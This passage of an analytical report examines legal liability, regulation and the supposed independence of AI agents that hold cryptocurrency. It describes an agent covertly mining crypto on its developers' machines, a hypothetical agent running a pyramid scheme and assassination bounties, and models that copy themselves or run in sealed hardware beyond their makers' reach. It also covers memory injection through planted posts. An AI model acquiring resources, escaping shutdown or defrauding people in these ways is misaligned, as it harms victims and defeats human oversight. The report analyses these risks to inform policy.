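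A new EU product liability directive makes manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and does not cover purely financial loss, so it is unlikely to help most people whose agents send cryptocurrency to a thief.

Token holders may be more exposed to liability than they realise. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, won a judgment of about $644,000 against a DAO for running an unregistered trading platform. The court accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the agency could sue. The DAO never appeared in court, so the judgment is a weak precedent.

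*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) went further. A federal judge in California allowed a claim that the DAO was a general partnership, whose partners can each be personally liable for its debts. He also let the case proceed against three large investors as alleged partners, including Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose name ai16z had imitated. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. The three investors had allegedly been active in running the DAO, and the judge dismissed a fourth investor for lack of such allegations. Someone who bought a few ai16z tokens and never voted would be much harder to treat as a partner.

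A further difficulty is that US manipulation law usually depends on state of mind. Under the CFTC's Rule 180.1, the agency must show that someone used a deceptive scheme intentionally or recklessly. Under Rule 180.2, it must show specific intent to create an artificial price. An operator who orders an agent to praise a coin and then sells as the price rises could clearly be accused of manipulation. Liability is less clear if the operator only tells the agent to make money, and the agent adopts the strategy of praising its own holdings to raise their price. The CFTC could try to prove recklessness, especially if the operator noticed and let it continue.

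EU law depends less on intent. Article 91 of the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers behaviour likely to give false or misleading signals about a crypto-asset, unless it had a legitimate reason. It also covers people who hold a coin, praise it in the media and profit from the effect without disclosing their interest. An operator could find it hard to blame the model for posts like these. But these provisions apply only to crypto-assets that have been admitted to a trading platform or for which someone has requested admission, so many new memecoins fall outside them.

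The ai16z class action could not have settled who is liable for a truly autonomous agent, because its central allegation was that people ran the fund. If that was true, the dispute was about people misdescribing their own conduct, and there were no autonomous trades to attribute to anyone. If it was false, the case was left with the claims about insiders' sales and the replacement of the token.

### Rules in force and official guidance

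Most binding rules that could apply to trading agents predate them. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, requires the employees mainly responsible for designing a firm's stock-trading algorithms to register. In the EU, investment firms that use trading algorithms must notify their regulator, test their systems and be able to cancel all outstanding orders. These rules ensure that a regulator can find a responsible person, but they don't cover anonymous developers with memecoin agents because they apply to licensed firms in conventional markets.

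In February 2025, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a statement saying that a typical memecoin is not a security, because its buyers are not relying on a manager's efforts to earn a profit. Buyers therefore lack the protection of federal securities law, although other laws against fraud still apply. The statement has no legal force, and it does not cover products that merely use the memecoin label to avoid the rules. ai16z does not fit the staff's description well, because it offered a fund with a manager. The class action did not test whether ai16z's token was a security under federal law, because it included no federal securities claim.

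In March 2026, the SEC and CFTC issued joint guidance that sorted tokens into five categories and classed 16 as digital commodities, according to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026). The guidance carries more weight than a staff statement because the agencies themselves issued it. Both documents classify tokens but leave open who is responsible when software trades them.

Regulators have mainly told firms that their existing duties still apply when they use AI. CFTC staff told exchanges and brokers this in December 2024. A year later, FINRA used its annual oversight report to warn members about agents that act without human approval, exceed their intended authority or take steps that are hard to trace. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not plan new rules specifically for AI. In January 2026 it opened a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, including the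 effects of agents that act for consumers.

This approach works when a regulator can identify the firm. Wu concludes that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but that anonymous developers who use decentralised infrastructure remain an unresolved problem.

### Proposals and objections

One response is to make agents identifiable. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed activity logs and identifiers that would show when an AI agent is involved in an interaction and could link it to those responsible for it. Someone who received a payment from an agent would then know whom to contact if it went wrong. The paper acknowledged that people who run agents on their own equipment could avoid such measures, and that collecting the information could threaten privacy. Registration can also meet industry opposition. The CFTC proposed in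 2015 to register some automated traders and gain access to their source code, but withdrew the plan in 2020 after years of objections.

Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, but without human rights. A court could then fine an agent or order it to pay compensation, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. But an operator might put $500 in an agent's wallet, let it cause $500,000 of damage and escape liability. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues would still hold people liable if they enable or profit from the agent, particularly if they omitted required safeguards. By contrast, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

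The proposal also depends on being able to seize an agent's assets. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the blockchain level. But Wu reports that agents mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, and especially in USDC, whose issuer can block an address. A court order to the issuer could work against an agent that holds USDC, but not against one that holds SOL.

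Qu and colleagues doubt that liability alone would deter everyone, since some people release agents as experiments, for ideological reasons or to do harm. They also suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power, adding costs to fully automated participation and checking for humans in sensitive settings. These measures would also burden honest operators, and checks for humans would block agents that people have legitimately authorised to pay on their behalf.

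Lazar argued in October 2024 that a ban, though simpler, would probably be a mistake. He thought agents' activity would be very hard to identify and prevent, and that a ban would deprive people of software that could manage their affairs faithfully and with far more computing power than they have. He also expected limits on the speed or timing of trades to be hard to enforce, because capable agents and their human partners would find ways to profit within them. He preferred more open research and small, early experiments that would expose weaknesses before the stakes grew.

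His case for experiments is weaker when the people paying for them aren't the ones running them, which was true of most ai16z buyers. His point about enforcement is strong for agents whose operators hold their own keys, but less so for agents that depend on a company. After the Grok theft, Bankr blocked Grok's account and let its customers turn off payments triggered by posts on X. A regulator wouldn't have to detect every agent to require services like Bankr to set spending limits or check recipients. Such a rule wouldn't cover someone who runs ElizaOS at home with their own wallet.

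## Are crypto agents early examples of AI as an independent economic actor?

An independent economic actor would have to earn money, decide how to spend it and keep running even if the person who started it lost interest or wanted it to stop. Crypto agents have done some of these things, but people disagree about whether they are early steps towards independence or ordinary software with a wallet.

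In October 2024, Lazar called Truth Terminal, the X account that endorsed the GOAT memecoin, a harbinger of an economy full of AI agents. He did not think it was independent yet. Many people tried to trick the model into sending them money, but he pointed out that this was useless because it could act only through its creator, Andy Ayrey. He was struck by how agents, simple bots and people had spurred one another on. Markets and laws developed around human strengths and weaknesses, and he expected agents to behave in such varied ways that their combined effect would be hard to predict. He thought sudden crashes were likely, like those that high-speed trading programs have caused.

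Other accounts of the same events attribute more independence to the agents. Lazar wrote that Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal about $50,000 in Bitcoin. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) call this an investment that the agent secured independently. They also describe ai16z as a fund fully managed by an agent, although its developers were still writing the trading code when the token's price first rose sharply. Yet they report that Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust with human trustees to hold Truth Terminal's assets and guide its development.

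### How cryptocurrency could make an agent harder to stop

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that an agent with cryptocurrency can cause kinds of harm that an agent with ordinary money could not. In their main example, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. It runs the scheme through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves funds automatically when its conditions are met.

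Marino and Juels use "autonomy" to mean that nobody can easily stop or undo the scheme. A bank can freeze an account and often reverse a payment, but even a smart contract's creator usually can't delete it. The agent could keep collecting the proceeds, and if someone shut the agent down, the contract would still take money from new victims.

In the example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract that offers a bounty for killing them. "Anonymity" here means that a blockchain address does not name its owner. Investigators might be unable to trace the contract to the agent, or even to tell that an agent wrote it, so nobody would know how many similar schemes agents were running. "Automaticity" means that the contract pays as soon as someone meets its conditions, so strangers can work for the agent without trusting its promises or knowing what it is.

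The scenario is hypothetical, and the real incidents that Marino and Juels cite are much milder. In two of them, the Lobstar Wilde gift and the AIXBT theft, the agents lost money rather than taking it. The third is closer to an agent seeking resources for itself. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were training had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Miners earn coins by doing computation for a blockchain, so an agent that mines on its developers' machines is using their resources, not supporting itself. Still, the incident suggests that an agent may try to acquire money when its task does not require any.

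Marino and Juels want developers to test agents before release for a tendency to create scam contracts or hide transactions, even agents that aren't meant to have access to crypto. They also suggest limits on what an agent can hold and spend, wallets that require a human co-signature, reversible transactions, kill switches in the contracts that agents publish, and monitoring by exchanges and wallet companies.

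A spending limit would do little against the pyramid scheme, because the scheme brings money in. A human co-signature could prevent it if the wallet required one to publish a contract as well as to make a payment. But an operator who wanted the scheme to succeed would sign, or choose a wallet without the safeguard. Exchanges can monitor transactions without the operator's cooperation, though they will see agents that use their services most clearly.

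Marino and Juels concede several points to their critics. People usually have to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money at some point, and many exchanges identify their customers. Investigators can follow payments on a public ledger. Some contracts include ways to change or stop them, and Ethereum's record has been rolled back at least once. Better training may also make agents safe enough. Critics could add that people were already using crypto for pyramid schemes and criminal bounties before AI agents could. Marino and Juels answer that agents can work at a larger scale, make errors of their own and take intermediate steps that nobody requested.

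The argument about harm is fair, but it does not show that the agent is an independent economic actor. In the example, a person starts the agent, gives it a wallet and sets its goal. The agent could do all the damage described even if its operator paid all its bills.

### Can an agent pay its own way?

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain itself without continuing human participation. Such an agent must work without real-time oversight, acquire and spend its own resources, move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapt when conditions change.

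They describe four levels on the way there. At level 1, a person supplies the money and accounts, and can shut the agent down by withdrawing them. At level 2, the agent covers its own costs, but its hosting company can still switch it off. At level 3, it rents new servers and copies itself onto them faster than anyone can remove the copies. At level 4, it also revises its own strategies and code, tests the changes and undoes those that fail.

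The threshold for level 2 is a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over a chosen period, such as a week. The, terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. One good week is not enough to meet the condition, because it depends on expected revenue. The agent would also need savings to survive bad weeks.

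Two figures in the paper allow a rough illustration. MiniMax, an AI company, reports that its M2.5 model can cost about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a full week. A LinkedIn post describes an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about $32 left. But the figures come from different systems, and the $1 may not include all the costs in the formula. If the missing costs added a fifth to the total, the agent would lose money.

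Qu and colleagues also cited agents' poor performance on paid work as a barrier. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In the 2025 results that Qu and colleagues used, leading agents succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time. Agents have been improving quickly, so that figure is a poor guide to what they can do now.

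An agent that can do the work may still be unable to support itself. The people running the test choose the projects, provide the instructions and pay for the computing. A self-supporting agent would have to find clients, agree prices, keep an account on a freelance site, collect payment and deal with dissatisfied customers. It would also have to earn more than it spent on the work. Qu and colleagues complained that no comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and costs together, and even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would not show whether an agent could make a profit.

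They reply to sceptics that an agent need not be good at everything or profitable all the time. A narrow business that is cheap to run, plus some savings, could be enough. That seems right, and falling costs make it more plausible. But they accept that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026.

Qu and colleagues suggest that developers might build an economically independent agent because one that relies less on any single platform could be a more reliable source of income. They consider three arrangements for the agent's copies: each keeps its own money, all share a wallet with the developer, or each keeps a private wallet and passes on part of its surplus as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A developer with access to a shared wallet could stop the copies by emptying it, so the commercial motive favours agents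 that are not fully independent.

### What a wallet does not change

A wallet contributes less to an agent's independence than its promoters suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic research initiative IC3, lists the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a common misconception. Juels was one of the survey's two editors, so this caution does not come from opponents of his paper with Marino.

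Allen and colleagues separate two meanings of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following a fixed script, and "execution autonomy" if others cannot easily tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither. It lets software make payments without asking a person each time, which Allen and colleagues call automation, but whoever runs the server can still turn the software off.

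An ordinary ElizaOS agent fits this description well, since its operator can remove the trading plugin or stop the program at any time. Even a large balance would not change this, because paying for a server does not let the agent stop the server's owner from unplugging it.

The same survey warns that such systems may later become "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody could shut down. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but they could not complete the whole process of copying themselves to outside computers. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

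Those results may not last. The survey cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace is increasing. More capable models will still face identity checks, but they may get better at getting past them.

### Agents that lock out their makers

Some developers have deliberately given up control of an agent's accounts by running the agent in a trusted execution environment, a form of sealed hardware. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an early attempt, an agent called TEE_HEE with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. Hu and colleagues call it the first complete ElizaOS agent in such hardware, though *setting your pet rock free* does not mention ElizaOS.

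The sealed program generated the wallet's key and never released it. It also changed the passwords for the agent's email and X accounts, removed any linked phone number and connected apps, and ended existing sessions. The agent then posted every 30 minutes, and its makers could not secretly post in its place. This is much better evidence that an agent acted without hidden human control than anything available for the ai16z fund.

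However, the agent was not independent. After seven days, the program would give the agent's makers the account credentials. The agent also relied on an outside service, OpenRouter, to run its language model honestly. Because it ran on a single machine, its makers could unplug it.

ElizaOS developers can now use similar hardware through the blockchain network Oasis. Oasis' *The Agentic Web* promotes it as a way for anyone to confirm that an agent is following its code without interference. Oasis has an interest in the technology, but its own instructions show its limits. In Oasis' *Trustless AI Agent*, a guide to running ElizaOS on this hardware through a test network, the developer supplies an OpenAI key, funds the agent's blockchain address and rents a machine, initially for one hour. The agent will stop if nobody extends the rental, and it will lose its model if OpenAI closes the account.

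There are also other ways to interfere with an agent on sealed hardware. Allen and colleagues explain that, without extra protection, a host can interrupt the program and restore an earlier saved version, erasing whatever the agent has stored since. The hardware also does not prevent memory injection, because a sealed program will still store false posts.

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies a more ambitious experiment called Spore.fun, which a team at the computing network Phala launched in December 2024. Its ElizaOS agents ran in sealed hardware and were supposed to pay for themselves and reproduce. Each agent issued a memecoin, promoted it on X and used its treasury to rent computing power. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the software created one or more child agents with random changes to settings such as how often they posted. An agent that missed the target within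 a set time, for example 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

The original agent had two child agents, Adam and Eve. Later generations of six, four and one brought the number of descendants to 13. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running. Its coin was worth $1.1 million in total, and its wallet held about $114,000. At the illustrative cost of $1 an hour, the wallet would pay for about 13 years of operation if the agent could sell its holdings at their stated value.

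Spore.fun came closer than most projects to an agent that could fund itself, but its income depended on speculators wanting its memecoin, not on customers paying for useful work. Qu and colleagues consider this kind of income fragile because agents usually have no other source, and a change in a platform's rules could end it. The $500,000 threshold also measured market value, not revenue. A prewritten routine made the copy when the price was high enough, so the agent itself did not decide to reproduce.

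People remained involved in other ways. Traders and bots known as "snipers" watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought up each child's coins as soon as they appeared. A hastily written patch spread the money across seven possible launches, which annoyed ordinary buyers. A later version abandoned any launch with suspicious early purchases. Hu and Rong compare this to an evolutionary arms race, but the developers probably wrote the patches, so the adaptation was probably theirs rather than the agents'.

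One developer also told Hu and colleagues that his team had added a kill switch to Spore.fun that stopped an agent after its coin's value had fallen for two weeks. He recalled attackers filling an agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. An agent that runs without daily instructions from its maker can therefore still be easy for strangers to manipulate.

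Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed 10 recorded talks. The group was small and mostly from companies and projects in the field, but several were frank about how dependent the agents were. One said the models do not run on a blockchain and the agents use centralised platforms. Another said most agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. According to *Conversable Complexity* (2026), Hu and Rong have since argued that autonomy depends on infrastructure as well as on what the model can do.

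Removing these dependencies would make agents harder to control. One interviewee said it was very difficult to put a kill switch inside sealed hardware, or to prove that an agent had stopped for good. Buyers would also have to trust whoever controls the switch, though without one nobody could correct an agent that makes bad decisions. The interviewees' suggestions included human "counsellors" who could veto risky actions, but that would reduce the independence the hardware was meant to provide.

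### Does an agent need cryptocurrency?

An agent that buys things for a person does not need cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels list several products that let agents spend through existing bank accounts and card networks. Google and a group of payment companies have introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that supports conventional payments as well as stablecoins and other crypto.

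Another standard, x402, lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a code the web's designers set aside for online payments. Allen and colleagues explain that very small payments never caught on because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can make those decisions quickly under a policy its user sets once. This is a good reason to let agents pay, but the user still supplies the money and the policy. Allen and colleagues also think the crypto industry has not yet shown with figures that its systems serve agents better than centralised ones.

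Cryptocurrency matters more if no person or company is responsible for the agent. A bank normally checks its customers' identities, while a blockchain requires only a valid key. Qu and colleagues note that OpenRouter and some cloud services accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could in principle buy its model and server without a bank account. Crypto is therefore more useful to fully independent agents, which nobody has yet built, than to the agents that already shop for people.

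Even then, an agent's money could be frozen or lose value, depending on the currency it holds. Most x402 payments use stablecoins, and the companies that issue the largest ones can freeze them. An agent could save in SOL instead, but a fall in the price could leave it unable to pay its bills. After a 54 percent drop like the one Yu and colleagues recorded, savings meant to cover six months of running costs would last less than three.
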